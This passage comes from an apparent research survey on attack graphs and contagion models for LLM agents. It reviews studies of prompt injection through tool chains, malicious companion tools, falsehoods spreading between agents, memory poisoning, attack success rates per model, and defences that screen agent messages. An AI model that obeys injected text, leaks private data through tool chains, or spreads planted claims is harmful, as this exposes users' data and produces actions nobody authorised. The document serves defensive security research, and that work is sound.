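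| Invariant Labs | Labelled tool | One tool can follow another | Required labels present | Data leak or destruction |
| Luo and colleagues | Tool | Matching data type or observed data flow | Tool permitted | High-risk tool reached |
| Jung and colleagues | Tool | Effect can satisfy a precondition | Inputs, resources and access | Ten categories of outcome |
| Spera | Capability | Several capabilities enable another | All of them present | Forbidden capability |
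| Matsuoka | Condition or route | Logical "and" or "or" | Six shared conditions and a route | Damage across many agents |

Three parts of the older method still apply, whether the intruder exploits a bug or persuades a language model. Analysts can state what each step needs, chain the steps together, and find sets of changes that block every path in the model.

Attack graphs for agent systems need a different definition of vulnerability. A software flaw is either present or absent on a given machine, and a patch removes it, whereas an LLM's tendency to follow an attacker's text varies with the model, the wording, the task and the surrounding defences. ATAG treats this tendency as either present or absent when it draws the graph, and uses the success rate only afterwards, for ranking.

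A yes-or-no link is often a sensible approximation for reachability, because even an attack that rarely works may succeed after enough attempts. Analysts should therefore keep a link on the graph even after a defence has made it much weaker. A model update can raise or lower an attack's success rate even if nothing else in the system changes, so analysts have to measure the rate again after each update.

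Analysts should also define cut sets more strictly, counting only changes that software outside the model enforces on every route to the action. Matsuoka proposes testing such a cut by enforcing it completely, such as by blocking all outgoing traffic, and letting capable models try to recover the missing ability by combining their other tools. If the models succeed, the graph was missing a link.

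## Analysis of real agent code and public tools

The formal models mostly start from an analyst's description of an agent system. Several research groups have instead extracted graphs from software that people use, and some have run the attacks their graphs predicted. These tests are the closest agent research has come to the exercise in which human attackers checked MulVAL's predictions, although the researchers who drew the attack paths also carried out the attacks.

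### Graphs from source code

A developer usually gives an agent a tool by adding it to a list in one line of code. An ordinary code analyser detects a function call containing a list, but does not detect that text from one tool may now lead the model to call another. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds these connections. Its graph has nodes for agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies. The edges record which parts belong together, which tools each agent can call, which other agents it can hand work to, and where data can flow. If an agent needs a person's approval to send mail, the approval becomes a node between the agent and the mail tool.

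In one AgentFlow example, a research agent searches the web and can hand work to a second agent that sends mail. The model decides at run time whether the first agent searches, whether it hands anything over, and whether the second sends a message, so AgentFlow includes every transfer that the code permits. In 5,399 agent programs, it found 238 cases in which untrusted input could pass through an agent to a powerful tool. Static analysis, which reads code without running it, can establish that such a path exists but not how often a model will take it.

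*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a program that starts by looking for sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and builds a small graph around each one. The graph records whether an input from the agent may reach the operation and whether the code seems to contain a guard. Three tools can contain the same line for running a command but carry different risks. The first might pass the agent's text straight to that line, the second might overwrite the text with a constant, and the third might accept only approved commands.

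AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 open-source repositories in about 51 minutes. It traced an input to 41% of them and found a possible guard for 13%. It traced an input to 84% of file writes but only 11% of calls to external tools, which were the largest category. Because the program follows data only locally and cannot reliably trace it across a whole codebase, it can miss paths, especially between tools, where a toolchain attack would spread.

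Cui does not report AgentSecGraph's precision, meaning the share of its warnings that are correct. The paper's 91.1% figure is the share of known security details that the graph retained in nine test cases, not precision. Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours by hand. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. These 22 are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate precision, but they indicate that an agent's input can reach a dangerous operation without giving an attacker anything useful.

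### Tools flagged from their descriptions

Every MCP server supplies descriptions of its tools, which makes a much larger survey possible. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers for three abilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending information out. Toxic flow analysis looks for the same three abilities in a data leak. A language model labeled each tool from its description and input specification, and three people reviewed the labels.

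This step flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. The researchers then had an agent in Cursor, a code editor, try to use each flagged tool, and checked the logs for signs of the predicted ability, such as planted fake secrets appearing in a message. They confirmed the predicted ability in 1,062 tools, 19% of those flagged and 8.7% of all tools.

The 1,062 tools are best read as a minimum, because the other 4,604 are not necessarily harmless. About 30% of the servers required access tokens that were hard to get, for example because registration needed a credit card. Others needed a complex setup, such as a database, and several did not run reliably even when set up correctly. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many tools dropped out for each reason, so the 19% figure does not separate tools that lack the ability from tools that nobody could test. Misread descriptions probably explain only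 a small part of the loss, since the reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the labels the model assigned.

The true count could be higher than 5,666, because nobody ran the tools that the first step had passed as safe. The reviewers agreed that the model had missed few abilities, but they read the same descriptions as the model, so both would have missed anything a tool does that its description leaves out.

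Among the confirmed tools, 487 can bring in outside text, 406 can read private data and 190 can send information out. Taking one from each group gives about 37.6 million possible chains. A graph built only from labels would include all of them, but a real agent has only the tools its user has installed. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so an attacker will usually need a user who has combined several servers, each of which may look acceptable alone.

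### From a chain on paper to a working attack

Zhao and colleagues tested ten of these chains, built from popular tools. Nine of the chains randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used a single mail server. In each trial, a user made a routine request that led the agent to read the attacker's text, and the researchers checked whether private data reached an address they controlled. They had set Cursor to run every tool call without asking for approval.

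Nine of the ten chains worked at least once in ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. Successes per chain ranged from zero to eight. The number of chains that worked suggests that most of the predicted paths exist, but the success rate is closer to the kind of estimate used in a probabilistic attack graph.

The attacker's text entered the agent's context in every trial, so the failures came later, mostly in the actions the model selected. The chain that failed all ten times joined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool that creates folders for a music collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attack is more likely to succeed when the tools have related purposes, which is plausible, though ten chains are few. A graph built from labels would treat the failed chain the same as the one that worked eight times. Ten failures are too few to justify deleting its path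 from the graph, since a chain with a true success rate of 5% would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a chain of tools is valid in theory and whether an agent follows it. The study covered 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools. It started from tools that contain a dangerous operation and worked backwards to tools that could supply that operation's input, either directly or by saving something that a later tool reads. A language model then discarded combinations that made no sense as a task, which left 2,388 chains.

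The researchers checked 200 of these chains by hand and found that 91.5% were correct at every link. Yet agents running on GPT-5.1 completed the chains in only 27% of runs when the user's request contained no attack and listed the steps in order. In failed runs, the agents used the wrong input, lacked a file that an earlier step should have created, or chose a different tool. After another model rewrote each request to fix these failures, the agents completed the chains in 95% of runs.

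Attacks improved in the same way. In a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the first version of each attack worked in 18% of trials, while versions altered to get past the model's safeguards worked in 89%. These rates do not apply to an average chain, because Wu and colleagues already knew that all 100 vulnerabilities could be exploited. But testing only one fixed attack text can greatly understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

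They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool alone would have missed most of them. In 225 cases, the attacker was the user giving the agent its instructions. The other 140 began with outside content, such as a web page, and only these are relevant to a compromised tool.

### The same chain under different models

Zhao and colleagues also tested one chain under several models. It fetches a web page, reads a private file and sends the contents by mail, which makes it the same toolchain as agent A's F, R and M in the two-agent example. They used three versions of the attacker's text and five client programs (the applications through which a user runs the agent), with five trials of each combination. Adding up their results gives:

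| Model | Successful trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |

The chain of tools was the same throughout, so a link's weight depends on more than the tools and can't be taken from a catalogue of them. If agent A switched from DeepSeek R1 to GPT-5, its attack graph would not change, but the measured chance of a leak would fall from 75% to zero.

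The client program can matter too. Nine of the twelve successful attacks on GPT-4.1 were in one client, Codex, although Zhao and colleagues describe each model as behaving similarly across clients. The attack worked in 60% of trials in Codex and 5% in the other clients combined, so GPT-4.1's average of 16% underestimates the success rate in Codex and overestimates it elsewhere.

The link should stay on the graph even for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because a true success rate of 4% would produce 75 failures in a row about one time in twenty if the trials were independent. The researchers also tried only three texts and did not keep revising them for the models that resisted. All of the named models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are no guide to current agents, and the spread between models is the more lasting result.

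*Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues from the 2026 NDSS security conference, studies a malicious tool that sits among an agent's legitimate ones. The tool is described as preparing another tool's input or checking its output, so the agent calls it just before or after the other tool. It can then request data that the agent holds ("harvesting") or return altered data ("polluting"). For example, a tool that offers to format queries for a video search can change what the agent searches for.

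Li and colleagues' program, Chord, writes a malicious companion for each tool it tests, then gives an agent running on GPT-4o five tasks that call for the tested tool. If the agent calls the companion too rarely, Chord rewrites the companion's description and tries again. Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, but could run only 66 of them because the rest needed paid accounts or complicated setups.

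Chord inserted a companion next to 50 of the 66 tools (76%). The companions could harvest data in 48 cases and pollute it in 45. Each count includes any tool for which the attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds. A tool can be "vulnerable" in this sense without containing a bug, because the attack relies on the agent accepting a false claim about how the tool should be used. The new link appears on the graph only when someone installs the companion.

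Li and colleagues then tested the LangChain companions on two other models. When the companion was meant to run first, the attack succeeded in 75% of trials with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS 120B and 26% with Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three. Llama 4 Scout often failed to identify dependencies between tools, so it missed the false one too. Chord had also tuned the companions on GPT-4o, which may have exaggerated the difference.

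The two studies probably disagree because the attacks require the model to take different actions. Sending a private file to a stranger has nothing to do with the user's task, so a well-trained model may refuse. A companion tool appears to help with the task, so a model that interprets the task well may be more likely to use it. An analyst therefore cannot use one resistance score per model for every link in the attack graph.

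### Guardrails and paths in coding agents

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph of an agent's code with tests of the running agent. The nodes are parts of the code, such as functions, and the edges show which part calls which and how data and control pass between them. AgentLens uses public vulnerability reports and a search of the code by Claude to mark nodes that may have a weakness. It also adds the agent's guardrails to the graph, recording which part each one protects, how it works and the exact rule it enforces.

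In this graph, a guardrail becomes a condition that the test attack has to satisfy or get around, whereas a filter in ATAG removes a link.

Aider, a coding assistant, asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but does not check where the address leads. AgentLens combined this gap with a second one in the code that fetches the page, and got Aider to send a request to an internal address of a cloud service. A model that recorded only whether a guardrail was present would have removed this attack path.

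To find paths, AgentLens searches from the points where outside text can enter to the sensitive operations. It merges paths that share the same start, end and weaknesses, then tests each remaining path in a conversation of up to five turns. Lv and colleagues applied it to five open-source agents:

| Agent | Paths tested | Vulnerabilities validated |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 12 | 6 |
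| Goose | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 44 |

The agents average 14 paths each, and the number of vulnerabilities is 62.86% of the number of paths. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

The 62.86% share is high partly because AgentLens had already focused on paths with suspected weaknesses. AgentLens also writes both the user's messages and any poisoned content. In the Aider case, the user's own messages asked for the internal address. The share therefore measures what an auditor who controls the whole conversation can trigger. An attacker who controls only one web page or one tool would probably succeed less often.

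AgentLens was compared with Agent Audit, a static analyser, and AgentFuzz, which sends test messages to a running agent. The comparison used Langflow, a platform for building agents, and Aider.

| Agent | AgentLens | Agent Audit | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Aider | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Agent Audit's zero on Langflow means that the researchers checked its warnings and found none to be valid. For example, it had reported dummy passwords in test files as exposed credentials. In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 chains of calls leading to 44 sensitive operations, but none of its 30 test messages reached one. AgentFuzz relies on a single message, and some operations become available only after several turns. The comparison covers only two agents and comes from AgentLens's own developers, but the failures they describe are specific enough to be informative.

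Lv and colleagues also tested whether AgentLens misses attack paths, using 20 known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 and missed five, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens runs on, found at most two without the graph.

### What share of predictions works

| Study | Source of the predictions | Tested | Worked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, tools | Tool descriptions | 5,666 tools, many of which would not run | 1,062 | 19% |
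| Zhao and colleagues, chains | Confirmed tools | 10 chains, 100 trials | 9 chains, 36 trials | 90% of chains, 36% of trials |
| Wu and colleagues | Tool code and descriptions | 2,388 chains | 365 vulnerabilities | 15 per 100 chains |
| Li and colleagues | A malicious companion for each tool | 66 tools | 50 | 76% |
| Lv and colleagues | Agent code and suspected weaknesses | 70 paths | 44 vulnerabilities | 63% |

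These shares range from 15% to 90% largely because the studies count different things. Studies report higher shares when they filter candidates heavily before testing or accept a single success in several attempts. The 36% is the most useful figure for estimating how often a chain drawn from tool labels would work, but it comes from ten chains in one client program.

Analysis based on tool descriptions overstates the risk, because descriptions show what a tool can do but not whether an agent would use it that way. Code can reveal a link that no description mentions, such as a file that one tool writes and another runs, but it cannot show what the model will choose. Running the agent shows this only for the model, client and text tested. It therefore makes sense to draw the links from descriptions and code, and to attach a success rate only to links that have been tested, along with the test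 conditions.

Almost all this testing covers paths that a graph had already predicted. MulVAL's worst errors were on machines it had classified as safe, and a study that tests only predicted paths cannot detect such errors. The OpenClaw test is the main exception, and it used flaws that people had already found. Some methods also exclude classes of path by design. *AgentRaft* (2026) builds its tests from every route between a tool that retrieves data and one that sends it, except routes that contain a loop, so its tests would never exercise the feedback between agents A and B in version 2 of the example.

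## Experiments on spread between agents

The researchers who tested real agent code mostly checked whether a given attack path works. Others have corrupted one agent or message in a working team and counted how many other agents the corruption spread to. They can use these counts to estimate the transmission probability β and recovery rate δ of a contagion model.

The best-known early demonstrations, all from 2024, used content that copies itself. Morris II spread between AI email assistants, and in Agent Smith a single image spread through a large simulated population of agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) describes a third, Prompt Infection, in which an injected prompt copied itself across connected agents. More powerful models carried out that attack more effectively. The models in these demonstrations are now several generations old. Later work found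 that a false statement can spread without any instruction to copy it.

### A planted falsehood in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow one false claim through a team of agents. An agent counts as infected if its output states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim in order to reject it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i is infected in round t. The average of sᵢ(t) over all agents is the coverage, S(t). The model updates each agent by

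sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))],

where the product Π runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that i was already infected and has not recovered. In the second, each infected neighbour has an independent chance β of infecting i, and the bracket gives the chance that at least one succeeds. While few agents are infected, the equation reduces to the standard contagion model, with the same condition for growth, β × λ₁ > δ, where λ₁ is the graph's spectral radius.

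The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six popular agent frameworks, with three or four agents in each team. In MetaGPT and LangChain, agents work in sequence. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a coordinator directs several workers, and in AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read a shared conversation. The notice infected every agent in every run in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89% of agents in LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer to check the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

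The notice went into the first agent's standing instructions, which an attacker who controls only a web page could not edit. The experiment therefore measures what happens after a compromise, not how hard the initial compromise is.

### Entry point and wording

How far the falsehood spread depended heavily on which agent received it. In both frameworks with a coordinator, corrupting the coordinator infected 100% of the system, while corrupting a worker infected only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A single infected worker would be 25% of a four-agent team, so if these figures are average shares of such a team, the corrupted worker often didn't repeat the falsehood at all. One possible reason is that LangGraph's coordinator chooses which worker acts next, so the corrupted worker may never get a turn.

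Xie and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who could insert one message but could not change any agent's instructions. An attack succeeded if the team's final product contained the false claim. When the message stated the claim plainly, the attack succeeded in 0% to 12% of LangGraph runs, depending on the type of task, and in at most 3% of LangChain runs. When the message presented the same claim as an approved policy, the success rate rose to 100% on all three types of task in LangGraph and to between 85% and 97% in LangChain. Presenting the claim as an urgent security measure worked about as well.

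The graph was the same in all these runs, so the change must come from β, δ or both. Because the attacker chooses the wording, the relevant β for a security analysis is the highest one the attacker can achieve. Success also depends on the framework. CrewAI has the same basic layout as LangGraph, but the policy framing succeeded in only 32% to 52% of CrewAI runs.

### Fitted values and the growth condition

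To estimate β and δ, the researchers ran teams of five agents for five rounds, repeating this 20 times for each layout. They planted a random codeword instead of a false claim and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. The spectral radii below follow from the paper's definitions of the layouts.

| Layout | λ₁ | β | δ | β × λ₁ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
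| Coordinator and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The growth condition wrongly predicts that the infection will shrink in the one-way chain. Like the one-way version of the two-agent example, the chain has a spectral radius of 0, so β × λ₁ is 0, which is below the δ of 0.005. Yet the infection reached 92% of the agents within five rounds. The error does not come from the update equation, which fits the chain's curve closely. Xie and colleagues present the condition as a test for early growth, but in a one-way graph it describes only the long run, and the codeword reaches the end of a five-agent chain well before then.

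Layouts with loops nearly always meet the condition, because δ is so close to zero that almost any β exceeds the threshold. δ is low partly because, once all five agents were infected, the researchers marked them as infected for the remaining rounds, so the data could not show any later recovery. Agents also have little reason to correct a meaningless codeword. The low δ values are therefore weak evidence that agents fail to correct real errors.

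The model fits real attacks less closely. The typical gap between the fitted curve and the observed coverage was 3 to 7 percentage points for the codeword and about 17 points for the attacks on the six frameworks. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same layout, but β was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph. With CrewAI's fitted values, β × λ₁ was about 19 times δ, far above the threshold, yet only 42% of the attacks with persuasive framing succeeded there. Being above the threshold is evidently a poor predictor of how often an attack reaches the final product.

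Xie and colleagues accept much of this. They call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Screening each message

The same paper presents a defence that screens messages between agents without changing who talks to whom. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It lets through claims that follow from the record, sends contradictory claims back to the sender for rewriting with the evidence against them, and treats the rest as uncertain. Speed mode forwards uncertain claims with a warning label, Balanced mode checks those from influential agents such as coordinators, and Strict mode checks them all.

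The researchers compared the three modes with self-review, in which each agent rereads its own output. They also compared them with two existing types of defence: AGrail, which checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard that restricts which agent may act next.

| Defence | Final product not infected | Usable and not infected | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
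| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard prevented most infections largely by stopping the team from finishing its work. Strict mode kept the team working but used 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review and took more than twice as long.

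The paper's headline figure is that the defence prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs, but this is an average for Speed mode over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. One kind, the plainly stated claim, usually fails even without a defence, and leaving it out lowers the average to 86%. The worst single result was 58%, for Speed mode in LangGraph against a claim presented as policy. The attacker did not adapt to the defence. The researchers built the knowledge base that the checks relied on, but many claims in real work have no reference to check against.

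Screening had almost no effect unless it could block or return messages. When it could only raise alerts, 3.1% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The defence slowed the spread but left the system above the epidemic threshold. For LangGraph without a defence, β × λ₁ − δ was 0.65, which means a small infection would initially grow by about 65% per round. Speed mode cut this to 12% and Strict mode to 7%. Final coverage fell from 80% to 18% and 4% respectively, because the infection spread so slowly that the task ended before it got far. A team of agents that keeps working for weeks might not get the same protection unless it can also remove existing infections.

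### Requests from another agent

Lupinacci and colleagues studied a single link in more detail. They tested whether 18 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, would run an attacker's program when the instruction came from the user, from a retrieved document, or from another agent that had read the document. They ran each of six versions of the attack up to three times and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the program even once. The last column below comes from counting each pair of model and attack version in the paper's detailed results.

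| Source of the instruction | Vulnerable models | Pairs in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | about 81% |

Most models resisted at least one of the six versions, so the 100% figure for requests from other agents is not a transmission probability. The route still made a large difference for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all six versions when it read them in a document, but ran five when another agent passed them on.

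Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. Their experiment does not fully isolate trust, because the message changed along with the sender. The document surrounded the command with pressure to obey, but the first agent passed on only the command, so the second agent saw fewer warning signs. The second agent's standing instructions also told it that other agents would ask it to carry out operations. A test in which a user sends the same bare command would help separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the wording.

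The result matters to defenders under either explanation. The first agent reads untrusted text but cannot run programs, and the second can run programs but has not seen where the request came from, as with agents A and B in the two-agent example. Separating these roles offers little protection if the request is passed on without a record of its origin.

An extra agent can also stop an attack. In a follow-up test on three models, the only available tool was a network utility that should accept only an address. Attacks from the user or a document still worked, by attaching a command to the address. When the request came through another agent, all three models extracted the address and ignored the rest. This protection disappeared when the tool had a built-in option for running other programs. The value of β for a link between agents therefore depends partly on the receiving agent's tools.

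### Errors that shrink along the chain

Errors can decrease as answers pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each later agent saw the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and gave each answer an error score from 0 to 1. Across 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

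Some of this fall may reflect a change of model. The averages for each position match the averages for each model, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and LLaMA-3-70B always last. A separate test that varied the order gives a fairer comparison. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, but 0.33 or 0.34 when it wrote after the other two models. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to have reduced its errors by about a fifth.

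The researchers also traced what happened to individual claims between one agent and the next:

| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Error preserved | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

Corrections were nearly five times as common as amplified errors. But later agents deleted or distorted some correct material, and average factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent that removes claims it cannot confirm will lower the error score but also lose some true ones.

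The contrast with *From Spark to Fire* probably comes from the kind of error. A model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it cannot do the same for a notice that a company has moved its data, and it has no reason to reject a codeword. If this explanation is right, δ depends as much on the content of the corruption as on the agents. Attackers are likely to choose claims that an agent cannot check. Jamshidi and colleagues did not test attacks. Their paper lists runs with planted errors and longer chains among its experiments, but reports no results for them.

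### Composing measured responses

β and δ describe a whole team with two numbers. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure how each agent responds to errors and then combine the responses in the order in which the agents ran. They call the method REPA. For each question, they run the same team twice, once normally and once with an error added to the input. Another language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four respects: factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.

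For each agent v, REPA fits two matrices from these pairs of runs:

change in input = Aᵥ × (changes in the source and in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = Mᵥ × (change in input)

A describes how errors enter the agent's input, and M describes whether the agent amplifies or dampens them. As an invented example with one type of error, suppose that the first agent passes on 80% of a change, half of this reaches the second agent's input, and the second agent passes on 90% of what it receives. The predicted change in the final answer is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36% of the original. When several routes lead to the final answer, REPA adds up their contributions:

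ŷ = C × (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) × M × B × z.

Here z is the measured change at the source, B places it in the inputs of the agents that receive it, and M applies every agent's response. Each further power of W carries the change across one more link, and L is the number of links in the longest route. I is the identity matrix, and C selects the final output.

REPA treats each turn an agent takes as a separate node, so the graph of a finished run has no cycles, even if the agents sent work back and forth. The sum therefore always ends, and REPA needs no epidemic threshold. It estimates how much corruption arrives in a run of a given length, which the growth condition does not describe in the one-way chain.

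Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six ways of organising a team, using questions held out from the fitting. They compared it with a direct regression that predicts the change in the final answer from the change at the source and ignores the steps between. Averaged over three models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured spread was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, where 1 would mean that all the test conditions were in the right order. This is good evidence that information about the steps inside a workflow helps to predict spread.

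REPA was much worse at estimating the size of the effect. Its average error was about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, only slightly better than 0.25 for direct regression. On questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. An administrator could reasonably use REPA to decide which arrangement to fix first, but not to estimate the chance of a harmful action.

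Other experiments in the paper compare an error that every agent reads with an error that only one agent reads. The shared error lowered the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the local error lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. By the same logic, a poisoned search tool should do more damage when the whole team uses it than when only one agent does.

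The experiments on REPA covered question answering with three Qwen models and used planted errors rather than attacks. Attacks may be harder to represent because REPA's response is linear, so halving the change in the input halves the predicted change in the output. An injected instruction can be a small change to a long document and still redirect everything the agent does, or it can have no effect. The scoring is also weak because the model that scored the changes received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence.

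### From a fitted curve to a prediction

A close fit shows that an equation can describe a curve that has already been observed. This is a fairly weak test for Xie and colleagues' codeword runs, because each fit adjusts two parameters to match four points. A stronger test is to use the β from one system to predict spread in another.

The reported figures suggest that such a prediction would fail. β is meant to describe how readily an agent takes up what it reads, while the graph alone accounts for the layout. Yet the fitted β for the codeword was 0.37 when every agent read every other, and 0.92 in the one-way chain. With β set to 0.37, the equation for the chain gives a final coverage of at most 60%, but the measured coverage was 92%. Agents in a busy conversation may repeat less of what any one message contains, in which case β changes with the number of neighbours.

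The fitting method also ignores where the infection starts, because it gives every agent the same initial value, the average coverage in the first round. But location mattered a great deal in the experiments with coordinators and workers. For a four-agent LangGraph team with one corrupted worker, and with β set to 0.47, the value fitted to real attacks on LangGraph, the equation predicts about 91% coverage after five rounds. The measured coverage for a corrupted worker was 9.7%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different falsehoods, but the gap is large. A likely cause is that workers follow the coordinator much more readily than the coordinator accepts what workers report, which a single β cannot express.

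An average coverage of 50% could mean that half the agents are infected in every run, or that all of them are infected in half the runs. The second pattern matters more to an operator, but it is less likely under the equation, which treats each neighbour's influence as independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* gives two reasons to expect it anyway. Agents built on similar models share weaknesses, and agents tend to reinforce each other's errors instead of judging them independently.

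REPA comes closer to real prediction, because it doesn't use the final answers to the questions on which it is tested. But it fits its matrices separately for each workflow, using 100 questions run through that workflow. It can therefore predict how a familiar team will handle a new question, but this doesn't test whether it can predict how a new team will behave. To test that, researchers would have to measure agents in some workflows, fix all the values, and publish predictions for another workflow before running it.

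They should also compare the results with plain reachability, which needs no fitted values. In the six frameworks Xie and colleagues tested, every agent is reachable from the first one, so an attack graph would predict 100% infection. That is right for five frameworks and 11 percentage points too high for LangChain. For the corrupted workers, reachability again predicts 100%, but the measured figures were 9.7% and 15.9%. A cascade model can improve most on reachability in cases like these, but the one fitted to LangGraph would have been almost as far off.

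## Experiments on corrupted memory

A memory store lets injected text outlast the session in which an agent read it, and another session can load the text days later, possibly for a different user. In an attack graph, the store therefore links sessions and users that never interact directly. It can also create a cycle in a system with only one agent, because the agent reads what it wrote earlier.

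In a contagion model, the memory store is a component with a very low recovery rate δ, and it can corrupt agents again after they recover. The monotonicity assumption fits a store better than it fits an agent's context, because an entry usually stays until someone deletes it.

### Early attacks

*AgentPoison* (2024) presents an attack by someone who can add entries directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. Many of these stores search by embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The attacker looks for a trigger phrase that gives any query containing it numbers close to those of the malicious entries. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned.

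*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires no direct access to the agent's memory store. The attacker, an ordinary user, sends queries that lead the agent to save misleading records, which can then affect other users of the same memory. The paper reports success rates of over 95% for injecting the records and over 70% for the whole attack on most datasets. Later studies assumed attackers with even less access, such as control of one document or one tool result.

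### Writing, retrieving and acting

A corrupted entry does harm only if the agent writes it, a later session retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it:

P(harm) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given written) × P(act, given retrieved).

This formula, unlike a product of rates from separate tests, is exact if researchers measure each rate only on the cases that passed the previous step.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. A document or message introduced a false rule, and a later task gave the agent a chance to apply it. *MemSecBench* counted an attack as successful only if service records confirmed the harm.

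*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) planted false facts about a user in documents and tested the three steps separately on six models. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) added an instruction to one tool result and followed the agent through a series of later tasks, using five memory systems.

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied memory shared by a team of three agents, one of them malicious. The malicious agent helped the team answer earlier questions correctly but added a false claim about a future question to its replies. The shared memory saved the whole conversation as a record of success.

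| Experiment | Written | Then retrieved | Then acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, average | 84% | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 47% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Yang and colleagues, Graphiti memory | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% |
| Ahn and Chang, medical questions | 99% | 100% | 80% | 79% |
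| Ahn and Chang, reasoning questions | 99% | 87% | 38% | 33% |

In the rows for Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacks target an agent's actions, and a separate program manages the agent's memory. The figures in the last column of those rows are products of rates from separate tests. For Ahn and Chang, "acted on" means the team gave the attacker's wrong answer.

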